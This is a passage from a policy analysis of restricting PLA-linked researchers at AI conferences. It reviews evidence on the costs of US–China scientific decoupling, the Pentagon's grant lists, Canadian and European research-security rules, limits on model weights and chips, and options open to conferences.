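Nobody has measured how long the PLA would need to replace a withheld method. Commey lists the time sophisticated actors need to find a substitute, by any route, among six unmeasured quantities. Researchers could estimate it by comparing how quickly Chinese laboratories match the methods American companies publish and the ones they keep secret. R1, released four months after o1, is one case for this comparison. If secret methods usually took years to match, the case for restriction would be much stronger.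 Researchers would have to allow for companies hiding their most valuable methods, which rivals try hardest to copy.

Researchers could also trace which earlier work PLA scientists build on from the references in the thousands of technical papers they publish in Chinese. For each foreign method cited, an analyst could check whether a Chinese group had published an equivalent by the time the PLA paper appeared. A long list of methods with no Chinese equivalent would show that open foreign research supplies something the PLA lacks, but not how long a replacement would have taken.

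The time between a method's publication and its use in the field is hard to observe. Wang and colleagues suggest watching the PLA's exercises, new unmanned systems, procurement contracts and transfers of personnel to civilian AI projects. If units began using new methods within months of publication, a lack of data or training could not be delaying them much, and withholding papers might slow them substantially. If the PLA kept buying data collection, testing and integration for methods that had been public for years, withholding newer ones would change little.

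## What would restrictions cost, and who would pay?

Nobody has measured the benefit of withholding papers, but researchers have measured some of the losses from an earlier break between American and Chinese science. In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage. The same year the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began investigating scientists who had failed to disclose foreign funding. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that officials openly investigated about 150 academic scientists under the initiative and criminally charged two dozen. Most of the prominent cases concerned ties to Chinese institutions that scientists had not declared, usually on grant applications.

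Federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021 under the Justice Department's China Initiative. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later, and the department retired the initiative's name soon afterwards.

Neither programme restricted publication, so the losses they caused are only a rough guide to what a conference rule would cost.

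### Effects on researchers' output

Several teams have estimated these losses with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how two similar groups of scientists changed after 2018. If the groups had been changing at the same rate before then and only one had ties that drew suspicion, a gap that opens afterwards is probably due to the new policies.

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to American life scientists. It compared 35,140 who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors all worked elsewhere. The gap between the two groups opened in 2019, before the pandemic, which could have distorted the result because it disrupted work with China more than with some other countries. The gap was also wider in fields that depended more on NIH money and Chinese partners.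 Several of the 12 scientists the team interviewed said they were now less willing to start projects with people in China.

*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) matched 6,926 US scientists who had published at least three papers with Chinese colleagues with 13,685 whose foreign collaborators all came from other countries, and compared their federal funding. Many in the first group moved to new subjects, and these scientists did not lose a significantly larger share of their funding than the comparison group. Moving did not help in the most sensitive fields, such as electronics and nanotechnology.

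Two other studies also looked at China. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) compared researchers in China who had worked closely with Americans to those who had worked closely with Europeans. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) studied scientists of Chinese ethnicity in the United States and researchers in China who had built mainly on American papers.

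| Study | Group affected | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | US life scientists with co-authors in China | US life scientists with other foreign co-authors | 2.1% fewer papers, 10.1% fewer citations |
| Li, Ma and colleagues | US scientists with several joint papers with China | Matched US scientists with other foreign co-authors | 17.5% less federal funding a year; 92% still publishing at the end of 2021, against 95% |
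| Flynn and colleagues | Ethnically Chinese scientists in the US | Matched scientists of other ethnicities in the US | 2–6% less output |
| Aghion and colleagues | Researchers in China with American co-authors | Researchers in China with European co-authors | 6% fewer citations, about 9% fewer papers in top journals |
| Flynn and colleagues | Researchers in China who relied on US papers | Researchers in China who relied on UK papers | No significant change in number of papers |

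The last two rows seem to conflict because they measure different losses. The Chinese researchers in Aghion's study lost co-authors. Those in Flynn's study could still read recent American work, but its share of their references fell by 10 to 12 percent. They published as many papers as before, though paper counts may miss a fall in quality. The results suggest that Chinese researchers gained more from working with Americans than from reading their work. A conference ban would therefore hurt Chinese laboratories mainly by cutting off the contacts that lead to joint work.

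The losses to individual researchers did not add up to a large national loss. Aghion and colleagues estimate that without the American restrictions Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 instead of 60,000, but that the restrictions reduced China's total number of papers by only 4 percent. They call the overall effect modest because Chinese output kept rising steeply. The 72,000 figure is a rough extrapolation, and they cite a similarly designed study that found a considerably smaller effect on individual researchers.

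### Joint publication since 2019

Data on joint papers cover far more researchers than these studies do, but the causes of the trends are harder to establish. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* analyzes more than seven million papers on 74 technologies and finds that joint US–Chinese work peaked in 2019. In 2016 nearly half of China's international collaborations in these fields involved scientists in the United States, and the share has since fallen to slightly more than a quarter. The institute attributes at least part of the decline to research security policies.

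*Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) reports that the fall began in 2019, before the pandemic, so travel limits cannot explain its start. It also reports that China's joint work with the United States fell more than its joint work with the European Union. Travel may explain some of the later decline, since by late 2025 daily flights between China and the United States were still below 30 percent of their pre-pandemic number.

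China's own growth is another explanation for the falling share of its papers with foreign co-authors. *The Securitization of Science* (Wagner, 2026) shows that this share fell from about 23 percent in 2018 to 18 percent in 2025. The number of such papers rose from about 140,000 to 230,000, but purely domestic papers multiplied faster. The share fell least where security policy was strictest, by 3 to 6 percentage points in computer science, engineering and physics, compared with 8 to 24 points in fields such as nursing, dentistry and psychology. Wagner concludes that scientists kept the partnerships they valued most and let weaker ones go.

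Wagner's figures cover co-authors from every country, so Chinese computer scientists' work with Americans could have fallen steeply if they found partners elsewhere. Wagner makes no causal claim, and counts of published papers cannot include partnerships that fear prevented.

Chinese policy has changed too. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that China's five-year plan for 2016 to 2020 had a separate programme for international scientific cooperation, but the two plans since have had none. It cautions against concluding that Beijing no longer cares about cooperation.

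The evidence from machine learning itself is mixed. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences. The share of machine learning papers with authors in more than one country fell sharply in 2020–2024, while in computer vision it rose to about 40 percent. The researchers speculate that worsening relations between China and the United States explain the fall. But if fear of security rules were the cause, it should also have reduced foreign collaboration in computer vision, which has at least as many military uses as machine learning theory.

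### Where AI researchers choose to work

American laboratories depend heavily on Chinese researchers, who do a quarter to a third of US AI research, according to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (quoted by Nikkei Asia, republished by KrASIA). In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions when NeurIPS accepted their papers in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten worked for Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

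The ten include influential people such as Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. He returned in 2023 to found Moonshot AI, which makes the open-weight Kimi models.

A survey by Xie and colleagues suggested a much larger exodus. They questioned 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at US universities in the winter of 2021–22. Sixty-one percent had thought about leaving the country, and 45 percent of those who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying again. The researchers warn that frightened scientists were probably more likely to answer, and the Carnegie data show that far fewer left than the survey might suggest. The number of Chinese scientists going home had also been rising for years before 2018, as Chinese universities offered better jobs.

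The United States seems to have lost more people by failing to attract them. Flynn and colleagues found that between 2016 and 2019, before any travel ban, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 15 percent less likely to enter an American doctoral programme and more likely to choose another English-speaking country. A computer science professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that it had become very hard to find any applicant from Tsinghua or Peking University.

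American institutions employed 59 percent of the top NeurIPS researchers that Sheehan's study sampled in 2019, and Chinese institutions employed 11 percent. A repeat of the study in 2022 found shares of 42 and 28 percent. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that China had moved ahead. Much of this change would have happened without any American policy, because China trains more researchers every year and can now offer them work at the frontier.

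Yongzhen Wang (2024), in *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions*, profiled 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent at 108 American universities and found that about half had started within the previous seven years. Wang takes this as a sign that older colleagues left. But rapid hiring would also produce a young faculty, and data from a single point in time cannot distinguish the two explanations.

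A conference rule that excluded large civilian universities could add to the recruitment problem. Doctoral students at Beihang who present at NeurIPS meet American professors and employers there, and some of them emigrate. Excluding Beihang would make its best graduates more likely to stay in China, where the PLA's suppliers could hire them.

### New conferences in China

China has begun to build alternatives. In July 2026 the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, until then mainly a trade fair and policy summit, held its first academic conference, WAICA, chaired by the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao. *姚期智领衔、首度亮相WAIC的学术平台，为何刚出道就对标A类论文* (Jin, 2026) reports that WAICA received 282 valid submissions and accepted 57, eight of them from abroad. Its organisers said that no outside factor should sway scholarship. They had probably started planning before the NeurIPS dispute in March,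 so WAICA is better evidence of a longer trend than of a reaction to it.

NeurIPS received more than 100 times as many submissions as WAICA that year, but WAICA's backers are trying to make its papers count for careers. Tencent, SenseTime and several other companies agreed to give a student with a first-author WAICA paper the same credit in campus recruiting as one with a paper in the China Computer Federation's top category. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on the NeurIPS 2026 organising committee, has argued on social media that Chinese researchers cannot always let others write the rules that decide their future.

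Official encouragement alone may not move Chinese researchers away from international venues. The federation had lowered the rank of IJCAI, another large international AI conference, but Chinese authors still submitted more papers to its 2026 meeting than anyone else, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. Visa problems then kept many from attending. Chinese researchers evidently still value these venues, and an outright ban would do more to move them than the lower ranking did.

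Both sides would lose reviewers and criticism in a split, even if every paper stayed online. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Wire China that American laboratories have adopted practices from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, just as Chinese laboratories built on Western network designs.

### What analysts could still read

Open publication also lets governments study each other's military research. Most of what outsiders know about AI in the PLA comes from documents Chinese institutions made public, including procurement notices, military journals and the security forces' own papers. American analysts used a commercial database to count more than 50,000 Chinese military and police papers on AI.

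Wagner warns that research that moves out of open journals can no longer be analyzed this way. Authors can also make published work harder to find by avoiding certain words. Wagner compared the titles and abstracts of about 9,000 Chinese computer science papers from before and after 2018 with those of papers worldwide. The word "jamming" became about half as common in the Chinese papers while it spread rapidly elsewhere, and "surveillance" declined only in China. But "drone" became several times more common, and military-sounding terms overall rose faster in China than worldwide. The sample is small and the results are preliminary, so the declines may reflect topics going out of fashion as well as caution.

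Barring PLA authors from NeurIPS would remove little of the available evidence about Chinese military research. They would still post preprints, and most of their papers appear only in Chinese. China could do much more damage by closing its databases. In 2023 CNKI, the largest of them, cut many foreign universities off from parts of its collection, including dissertations and conference proceedings. If China answered a Western ban by restricting access further, the United States would probably lose more intelligence than it denied the PLA, because American papers are much easier to get than Chinese military ones.

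### Safety research that rivals could share

Broad restrictions would also interrupt AI safety research, some of which benefits a country more when its rivals have it too. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. An accidental Soviet launch would have endangered Americans, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how American warheads worked.

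Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask which AI research meets the same test. They consider four dangers:

- The work could advance harmful AI capabilities everywhere.
- It could help the rival catch up.
- It could expose secrets.
- It could give a hostile partner an opening, for example to hide a backdoor in shared software.

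Training a model on human judgements of its answers makes it safer, but also more useful. Other safety research, such as testing whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, requires knowledge that governments keep secret.

They find two areas well suited to cooperation, verification (ways to check that another party is keeping its commitments about AI) and shared protocols (agreed procedures for handling AI safely). Both are of little use unless the rival takes part. In November 2024, for example, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and each side would need some way to check that the other was complying.

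Work on verification may need military-linked laboratories in particular, because their staff know how weapons systems operate. A ban based on institution would exclude them from discussing verification at a conference, whatever their paper contained. Governments could arrange separate meetings, as they did for nuclear testing, but academics meet far more easily and often. China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American safety papers have no foreign authors.

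### Costs for people with no military role

Researchers in Iran and Russia have fewer ways to replace what they lose than Chinese researchers do. China has a huge domestic research system, which Aghion and colleagues credit with absorbing much of the damage, but a lecturer in Tehran has no equivalent. Because of sanctions, the IEEE's Iranian members have already lost their benefits, Neuromatch's Iranian students their courses, and the *cadrille* team its ICLR talk. Military work was not the reason in any of these cases.

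Excluding researchers brings little obvious security benefit, since they can still read everything published. It may also strengthen China's position. Between 2005 and 2024, Iran rose from 35th to 25th among China's closest research partners by ASPI's measure, and Pakistan and Saudi Arabia rose much further.

The effects also vary by ethnicity. Flynn and colleagues found that doctoral enrolment fell even among students of Chinese descent who did not come from China. Li, Ma and colleagues found that 64 percent of the scientists with Chinese ties who stopped publishing were of Asian descent, compared with 56 percent of the whole group. *Pandora's Box* reports that Monica Bertagnolli, then director of the NIH, later acknowledged that government actions had created a "difficult climate" for Asian researchers.

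### Military demand as a threat to openness

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argued in a 2024 ICML position paper that military AI puts open research at risk, because as armed forces come to depend on machine learning for autonomous weapons, governments will see the whole field as a strategic asset and may impose misguided national security restrictions on it. On this view, researchers who want to keep publishing freely have a reason to press for limits on such weapons, and exclusion lists don't address the underlying problem.

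Military interest in a field makes restrictions more likely but not inevitable. Officials intervened in cryptography and laser optics because those fields mattered to defence. But the US military has also paid for much of the open research in machine learning, and it was during an arms build-up that the White House issued the 1985 directive protecting university science. The strictest American action against an AI model so far, the June 2026 order to Anthropic, came from fear of hacking rather than concern about weapons.

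### What the earlier losses say about a narrow rule

Supporters of restriction can fairly reply that some of these losses are intended if the aim is to slow a rival. Researchers in China lost citations too, and more of them were exposed. In 2018 about 146,000 Chinese researchers worked with Americans, while 99,000 Americans worked with Chinese colleagues. A government that cares about its relative position might accept similar losses on both sides. But the studies measure science in general. Chinese medical research may have suffered as much as anything the PLA uses, and Wagner's figures suggest that collaboration held up best in the fields that worry security officials.

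Supporters can also say that the studies measured the effects of arrests, grant investigations and visa delays, which are much more frightening than a rejected paper. They are right that a rule barring ten military academies from three conferences would not threaten any researcher's job in the United States, so the percentages in the table are not forecasts for such a rule. The percentages would fit a ban on all Chinese universities better, though even then machine learning might respond differently from the life sciences.

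The harm from a narrow rule would still depend on how people understood it. Flynn and colleagues found that the chilling effect began before the China Initiative, when there was hostile talk but no formal programme. The NeurIPS rule of March 2026 lasted four days and was never used to turn away a paper, yet weeks later some Chinese researchers were still deciding not to submit.

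## Which narrower measures could work?

Without restricting published papers, a government can decide which research it funds, which joint projects it allows and who receives advanced chips. Conferences can change their rules without excluding anyone they can legally admit. The value of each measure depends on whether anyone can enforce it, whether it denies armed forces something they need, and what drawbacks it has.

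### Conditions on Pentagon grants

The Department of War has more control over its grants than a conference has over submissions, because universities that want the money must disclose whom they work with. Its instructions for reviewing proposals (Department of War, 2026) bar universities from spending its money on fundamental research with organisations on any of 13 government lists. These include the 1286 list, the SDN list and the Entity List, so the ban covers NUDT, Huawei and the Moscow institute AIRI. Reviewers previously used four lists, according to the University of Illinois' *Department of Defense (DoW) Updated Risk Matrix*. The new rules took effect on 9 March 2026 (Northwestern University, *Department of Defense Issues Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research*, 2026).

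The ban on collaboration applies to joint work that a grant proposal describes. If an applicant has published with someone at a listed institution in the past five years, the department asks for steps to reduce the risk but tells reviewers not to reject the proposal for that reason. Its definition of affiliation includes visiting, honorary and postdoctoral posts but excludes students. An assistant secretary can waive the statutory ban on institutions on the Section 1286 list for a single grant.

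In July 2026 the Department of War added more than 25 institutions to the 1286 list, including Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to the University of Illinois. Kharon, a company that sells information on sanctions risks, describes three of the additions, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Shandong, as civilian research universities. The list is uneven in scope, since it includes all of Fudan but one laboratory at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, which works on multispectral images. The department gives no reasons for individual entries.

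In August 2026 the department audited 30 universities, with their future funding at stake. *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) reports that on 19 October the department announced that all 30 had "fully mitigated" the relationships it had identified. They had taken more than 80 "termination-related actions", some of them precautionary and aimed at organisations that are not on the list. Universities evidently comply when their funding is at stake. But they averaged fewer than three actions each, and the announcement does not describe the research that stopped, so outsiders cannot tell whether the PLA lost anything.

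Universities resented the audits more than the list itself. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents college presidents, objected that the department had implied wrongdoing without evidence (Hollingsworth, 2026, *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions*). Spreitzer said the council had helped create the first list, and most of its members had since moved away from partnerships with the institutions on it. She worried that the government would hold universities responsible for partnerships that predate the list. According to Physics World, the department has not explained why it chose these 30 universities.

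### What the House investigators found

Much of the evidence for tighter rules comes from *Fox in the Henhouse*, published in September 2025 by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committee found about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged Defense Department support and had co-authors in China. More than 700 involved what it calls China's defence research and industrial base, which includes the PLA, the Seven Sons, arms companies and universities that a state defence agency helps to run. Some of these institutions were blacklisted, but the Associated Press' *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military* points out that federal law did not forbid working with them.

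One paper the committee cites has authors from two American universities, Arizona State and Texas at Austin, and two Chinese ones, Beihang and Shanghai Jiao Tong. It is about Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical description of a series of choices under uncertainty. Reinforcement learning is built on the same mathematics. The US Navy paid for part of the work under a grant for planning the missions of autonomous swarms. The committee considers the military use obvious, but one could say the same of almost any paper on the subject, and Beihang's engineers could have read this one without helping to write it. A ban on joint work would have withheld only what the researchers told each other privately, such as what the Navy wanted from the project.

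The committee has better evidence from materials science. A document it obtained, which it attributes to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, says a 12-year partnership with an American professor helped China develop materials for advanced weapons. The committee also recounts the case of Ruopeng Liu, a doctoral student who worked on a microwave "invisibility cloak" at Duke University and allegedly passed the laboratory's unpublished work to China. Both cases involve years of shared laboratory work, which also worried the Corson panel in 1982. A rule on grants and partnerships can cover such work.

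According to the House Select Committee on China, the Pentagon promised to assess the damage in selected cases from the committee's reports, starting within 45 days of a December 2025 memo. A public summary of those assessments would be more useful than another count of joint papers.

### Whether the rules are working

The most direct attempt to answer this is *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?* (Stoff, Sava and Eads, 2026), the CRSI study of laboratories that China designates as defence laboratories. It found that 45 of them co-authored nearly 1,800 papers with American researchers between January 2019 and July 2025. Of these papers, 313 acknowledged US federal funding, worth at least $943.5 million in all, with nearly 72 percent of the money coming from the National Science Foundation (NSF). Stoff and colleagues conclude that such work continues "unabated".

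Stoff and colleagues' data end before October 2025, when the ban on funding research with institutions on the 1286 list began, so they cannot show whether the ban works. A good deal of this work did continue under earlier rules, which relied more on disclosure and risk reviews, though Stoff and colleagues acknowledge that papers can appear years after the work. The dollar figure also needs care, because it comes to about $3 million for each paper that acknowledged funding, and grants of that size usually pay for much more than one joint paper.

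The study also found that most of the laboratories leave "defence" out of their official English names. An American professor might therefore not recognise one, which weakens any rule that depends on names. Officials could fix much of this by publishing Chinese names and known aliases, as they already do for some entries on the 1286 list.

A list limited to designated defence laboratories would cover much less research than a broader one. Stoff had earlier counted about 27,000 papers from January 2019 to January 2025 that American institutions wrote with Chinese institutions tied to the military or to defence research. The papers with designated defence laboratories come to less than 7 percent of that number. Stoff has urged governments to forbid, by default, partnerships with organisations that belong to the armed forces, answer to state arms companies or hold an official defence designation.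 That standard would probably not cover Fudan as a whole. Stoff and colleagues also want Congress to pass the SAFE Research Act, which would go further by denying federal science funding to people and institutions that collaborate with certain Chinese organisations. The House added the bill to its defence authorisation act in September 2025, but Congress had not enacted it by February 2026.

Officials lack good evidence about what research security policies achieve. Jason Day of the Defense Department called for an urgent effort to find out, according to the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025). The GAO found that five federal agencies, including the Defense Department and the NSF, had not assessed whether their safeguards prevent discrimination in research security reviews. This matters because much of the harm from earlier investigations fell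 on scientists of Chinese descent.

China may also retaliate. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions* (2026) reported that after the October announcement, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of forcing American universities to take sides and promised "necessary steps" to protect Chinese institutions.

The grant rule is the most promising of the American measures as long as the list focuses on institutions tied to the armed forces and the arms industry. Each large civilian university the department adds extends the rule to more research with no military purpose. Shanghai Jiao Tong contributed to more ICLR papers in 2026 than any institution except Tsinghua, so listing it closes off a large part of the field to Americans on Pentagon grants.

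### Canadian and European rules on joint work

Canada restricts research grants by topic as well as by partner. Since May 2024 its main federal research funders have refused grants for work that aims to advance a sensitive technology if anyone on the project is affiliated with, or receives support from, an institution on a published list. The list names about 100 institutions, mostly Chinese military and defence universities, with some in Russia and Iran. A Canadian researcher can give up the affiliation before applying. Researchers sign a declaration, and the government checks a sample of the declarations.

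The topic test exempts much harmless work. A biologist who uses an existing image classifier to count cells is not trying to advance machine learning, so the policy does not apply. The test exempts much less machine learning research, because the government's list of sensitive technologies includes the whole field.

In Europe, universities do most of the checking. The Council of the European Union recommended in 2024 that governments and universities assess the risks of foreign partnerships, but it can't compel them to. Britain also vets visa applicants. Universities would have many collaborations to sort through. *AI entanglements*, a study by MERICS, a Berlin research institute that specialises in China, found 36,951 English-language AI papers from 2017 to 2022 with authors in both Europe and China. In 16,386 of them, or 44 percent, a Chinese author worked at an institution that the military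 controls or has close ties to.

Many of these papers were harmless, including work on medicine and the environment. MERICS therefore searched for terms linked to surveillance, cybersecurity and military uses, and checked the results against a list of institutions that posed a higher risk in those areas. One clear case was a 2022 paper on extracting data from satellite and aerial images, written by researchers at the PLA Information Engineering University and at the Bundeswehr University Munich, which belongs to the German armed forces. In another, a researcher at the University of Huddersfield worked on detecting "abnormal" behaviour in surveillance video with a Chinese university that runs joint laboratories with the police ministry.

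Screening by this combination of partner and subject would work poorly for conference submissions, because authors can reword an abstract and reviewers see only the paper. It would work much better at a university, where staff can ask a professor before the work begins what the project is for, who will visit whom and what data they will exchange. However, MERICS found that individual researchers usually start these collaborations without any agreement between their institutions, so officials who look only at formal agreements would miss most of them.

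MERICS does not want Europe to cut its AI ties with China. According to its figures, Chinese co-authors had contributed to 21 percent of Britain's AI papers by 2021. A ban on every institution with defence ties could affect a large share of that work, whereas a review that looks for joint research on target tracking with a PLA university would stop only a few projects.

### Model weights and chips

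A developer can release model weights in stages, give them only to approved users or keep them on its own servers. OpenAI tried staged release with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing progressively larger versions over nine months. Two researchers from Brown University reproduced the largest version in August, before OpenAI released it in November. In February 2023, Meta offered the first Llama model to researchers who applied, approving them individually. Someone put the weights online about a week later.

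Staged release can give software companies time to fix flaws that a new model might find, but it will not keep weights from an army for long, since the last stage is public. Keeping weights on a server works better, because the developer can check customers and close accounts, and export law treats withheld weights more strictly than published ones. Yet the PLA's suppliers can already use Chinese open models that trail the best closed ones by some months, so withholding American weights denies them only the newest abilities. It also prevents outside researchers from taking the strongest models apart to study them.

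Chips come closest to something that armed forces need and cannot easily replace. Training large models, or running them for many users, takes many processors, and few companies can make the best ones. The United States has required licences for exporting the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has since both tightened and loosened the rules. Smugglers have got some restricted chips into China. Chinese companies have also rented them in foreign data centres, so the Commerce Department extended its rules to remote access in November 2026.

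These chip controls do little to stop a single military unit from running a downloaded model, since a state can get the 64 processors that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3. They also reduce American companies' sales and encourage China to make its own chips, but they place almost no burden on university researchers in the United States.

### What conferences could change

NeurIPS could avoid most of the confusion of March 2026 by publishing one precise page of rules. The rules would specify that only the SDN list matters, on what date an author's affiliation counts, whether one affiliated co-author disqualifies a paper, and what "affiliated" means. The Department of War's definition, which leaves out students, is a usable model and, given its source, would be hard to dismiss as soft on China. The organisers could check affiliations at the abstract deadline, before anyone reviews the paper.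 These measures would not deprive any army of anything, but they would help stop a narrow legal duty from frightening away thousands of people it does not cover.

The organisers can't write a clear notice until the law is clear, so they would first need OFAC's written answer on blocked research institutes. If the answer is no, they could apply for a licence. OFAC could settle the matter for every venue by adding a publishing licence to its Russia programme, as it did for Iran in 2004. Supporters of sanctions might object that publication gives a blocked institute prestige. That benefit is real but small, and OFAC could exclude institutes it has blocked for making weapons.

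Conferences could also apply their existing weapons rules more consistently. The NeurIPS review form has no military category. NeurIPS could add one, with a few worked examples such as missile guidance, so that the clearest cases go to ethics reviewers. The category would apply equally to papers from an American defence contractor and from NUDT. It would flag few papers, and authors could avoid it by rewording theirs, so it would make clear what the community will not publish but would not slow weapons development.

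Disclosure of military funding would be easier to run. Accepted NeurIPS papers already include a statement of who paid for the work. The conference could add a field for defence funders from any country and publish the answers in a searchable form. Researchers might then finally be able to count how much military money, Chinese or American, supports the field. The answers would be incomplete, since only about half of the joint papers in the MERICS study disclosed a funder, and just seven named China's defence programme for basic research. Authors who disclosed PLA money might also attract suspicion that authors with Navy grants would not.

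Moving a conference's legal home is a much larger step. The non-profit organisation behind RISC-V, an open design for computer processors, similarly moved from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 because members worried about American trade restrictions. Three years later, members of Congress still urged the government to restrict Americans' work on RISC-V with Chinese organisations. A conference that moved would also remain exposed to American restrictions on its American reviewers. The organisers may gain more from threatening to move than from moving.

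### Refusing military money from every country

Some researchers think it is hypocritical to shun the PLA's scientists while taking the Pentagon's money, and would refuse both. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, explains his refusal in *Why Don't I Take Military Funding?* His doctoral research was on how people form mental maps of their surroundings. He later found that the Pentagon's research agency was interested in the work because it could help guide cruise missiles. He turned to medical AI instead, and offers his career as evidence that a computer scientist can manage without military grants.

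In April 2018 more than 50 AI researchers, led by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, announced a boycott of the South Korean university KAIST over an AI centre it had opened with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. They called it off within days, after KAIST's president promised that the university would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The demand was narrow, and KAIST cared about its foreign partners. NUDT could not make such a promise because it is a military university. Many German universities have adopted "civil clauses" that commit them to peaceful research.

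Critics reply that an army refused by universities will hire contractors, who publish less and face less outside scrutiny, and that military agencies fund a great deal of general science that anyone may read. Their best argument is that staff at a PLA academy cannot turn down military work as a professor in Munich can, so a campaign that succeeds only in democracies weakens only democracies. That argument has gained ground in Europe since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and in 2024 Bavaria passed a law forbidding its universities to adopt civil clauses.

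The critics are right that refusal is a poor way to slow a rival's army. Its supporters have a stronger case on fairness, since a rule that applies to every country does not single out Chinese scientists. They also have a stronger case on openness, if Simmons-Edler and colleagues are right that military demand invites restrictions. But armed forces increasingly buy AI from companies, which professors' refusals do not affect. Refusal makes sense as a personal decision or a university policy, but requiring it for publication at a conference would exclude a large amount of American research that has nothing to do with weapons.

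### The measures compared

In the table, something counts as needed if armed forces would struggle to replace it. The legal notice, OFAC guidance and move abroad are meant to protect open exchange, not to deny an army anything.

| Measure | Can anyone enforce it? | Does it deny an army something it needs? | What does it cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant ban on joint work with military and designated defence laboratories | Yes, on funded projects | Sometimes: unpublished know-how and laboratory access | Little, if the list stays short |
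| Same ban extended to large civilian universities | Yes, on funded projects | Rarely, since most of their research is unrelated | Much useful joint work, and fear among Chinese scientists |
| Canadian test of topic and partner | Mostly, through declarations and spot checks | Sometimes, as above | Moderate for machine learning, low for other fields |
| University review of each risky project | Only with trained staff and honest researchers | Yes, in a few clear cases | Staff time and some delay |
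| Staged release of weights | Only if developers agree | No, beyond a delay of months | Slower outside research |
| Keeping the strongest weights on servers | Yes, unless someone leaks or steals them | Only the newest abilities | Outsiders cannot study the weights |
| Limits on chips and computing services | Partly, because of smuggling and front companies | Yes, for training and large-scale use | Lost sales, and faster Chinese chipmaking |
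| Precise legal notice | Yes | No | Almost nothing |
| OFAC guidance or a publishing licence | Yes, if the Treasury agrees | No | Some prestige for blocked institutes |
| Ethics review of weapons papers | Only in obvious cases | Hardly ever | Reviewers' time |
| Disclosure of military funding | Partly, because authors report it themselves | No, but it informs analysts | Possible suspicion of those who disclose |
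| Moving the legal seat abroad | Slowly, and US law still binds American staff and reviewers | No | High legal and administrative costs |
| Refusing all military funding | By individuals and universities, mainly in democracies | Very little | Lost grants for civilian as well as military work |
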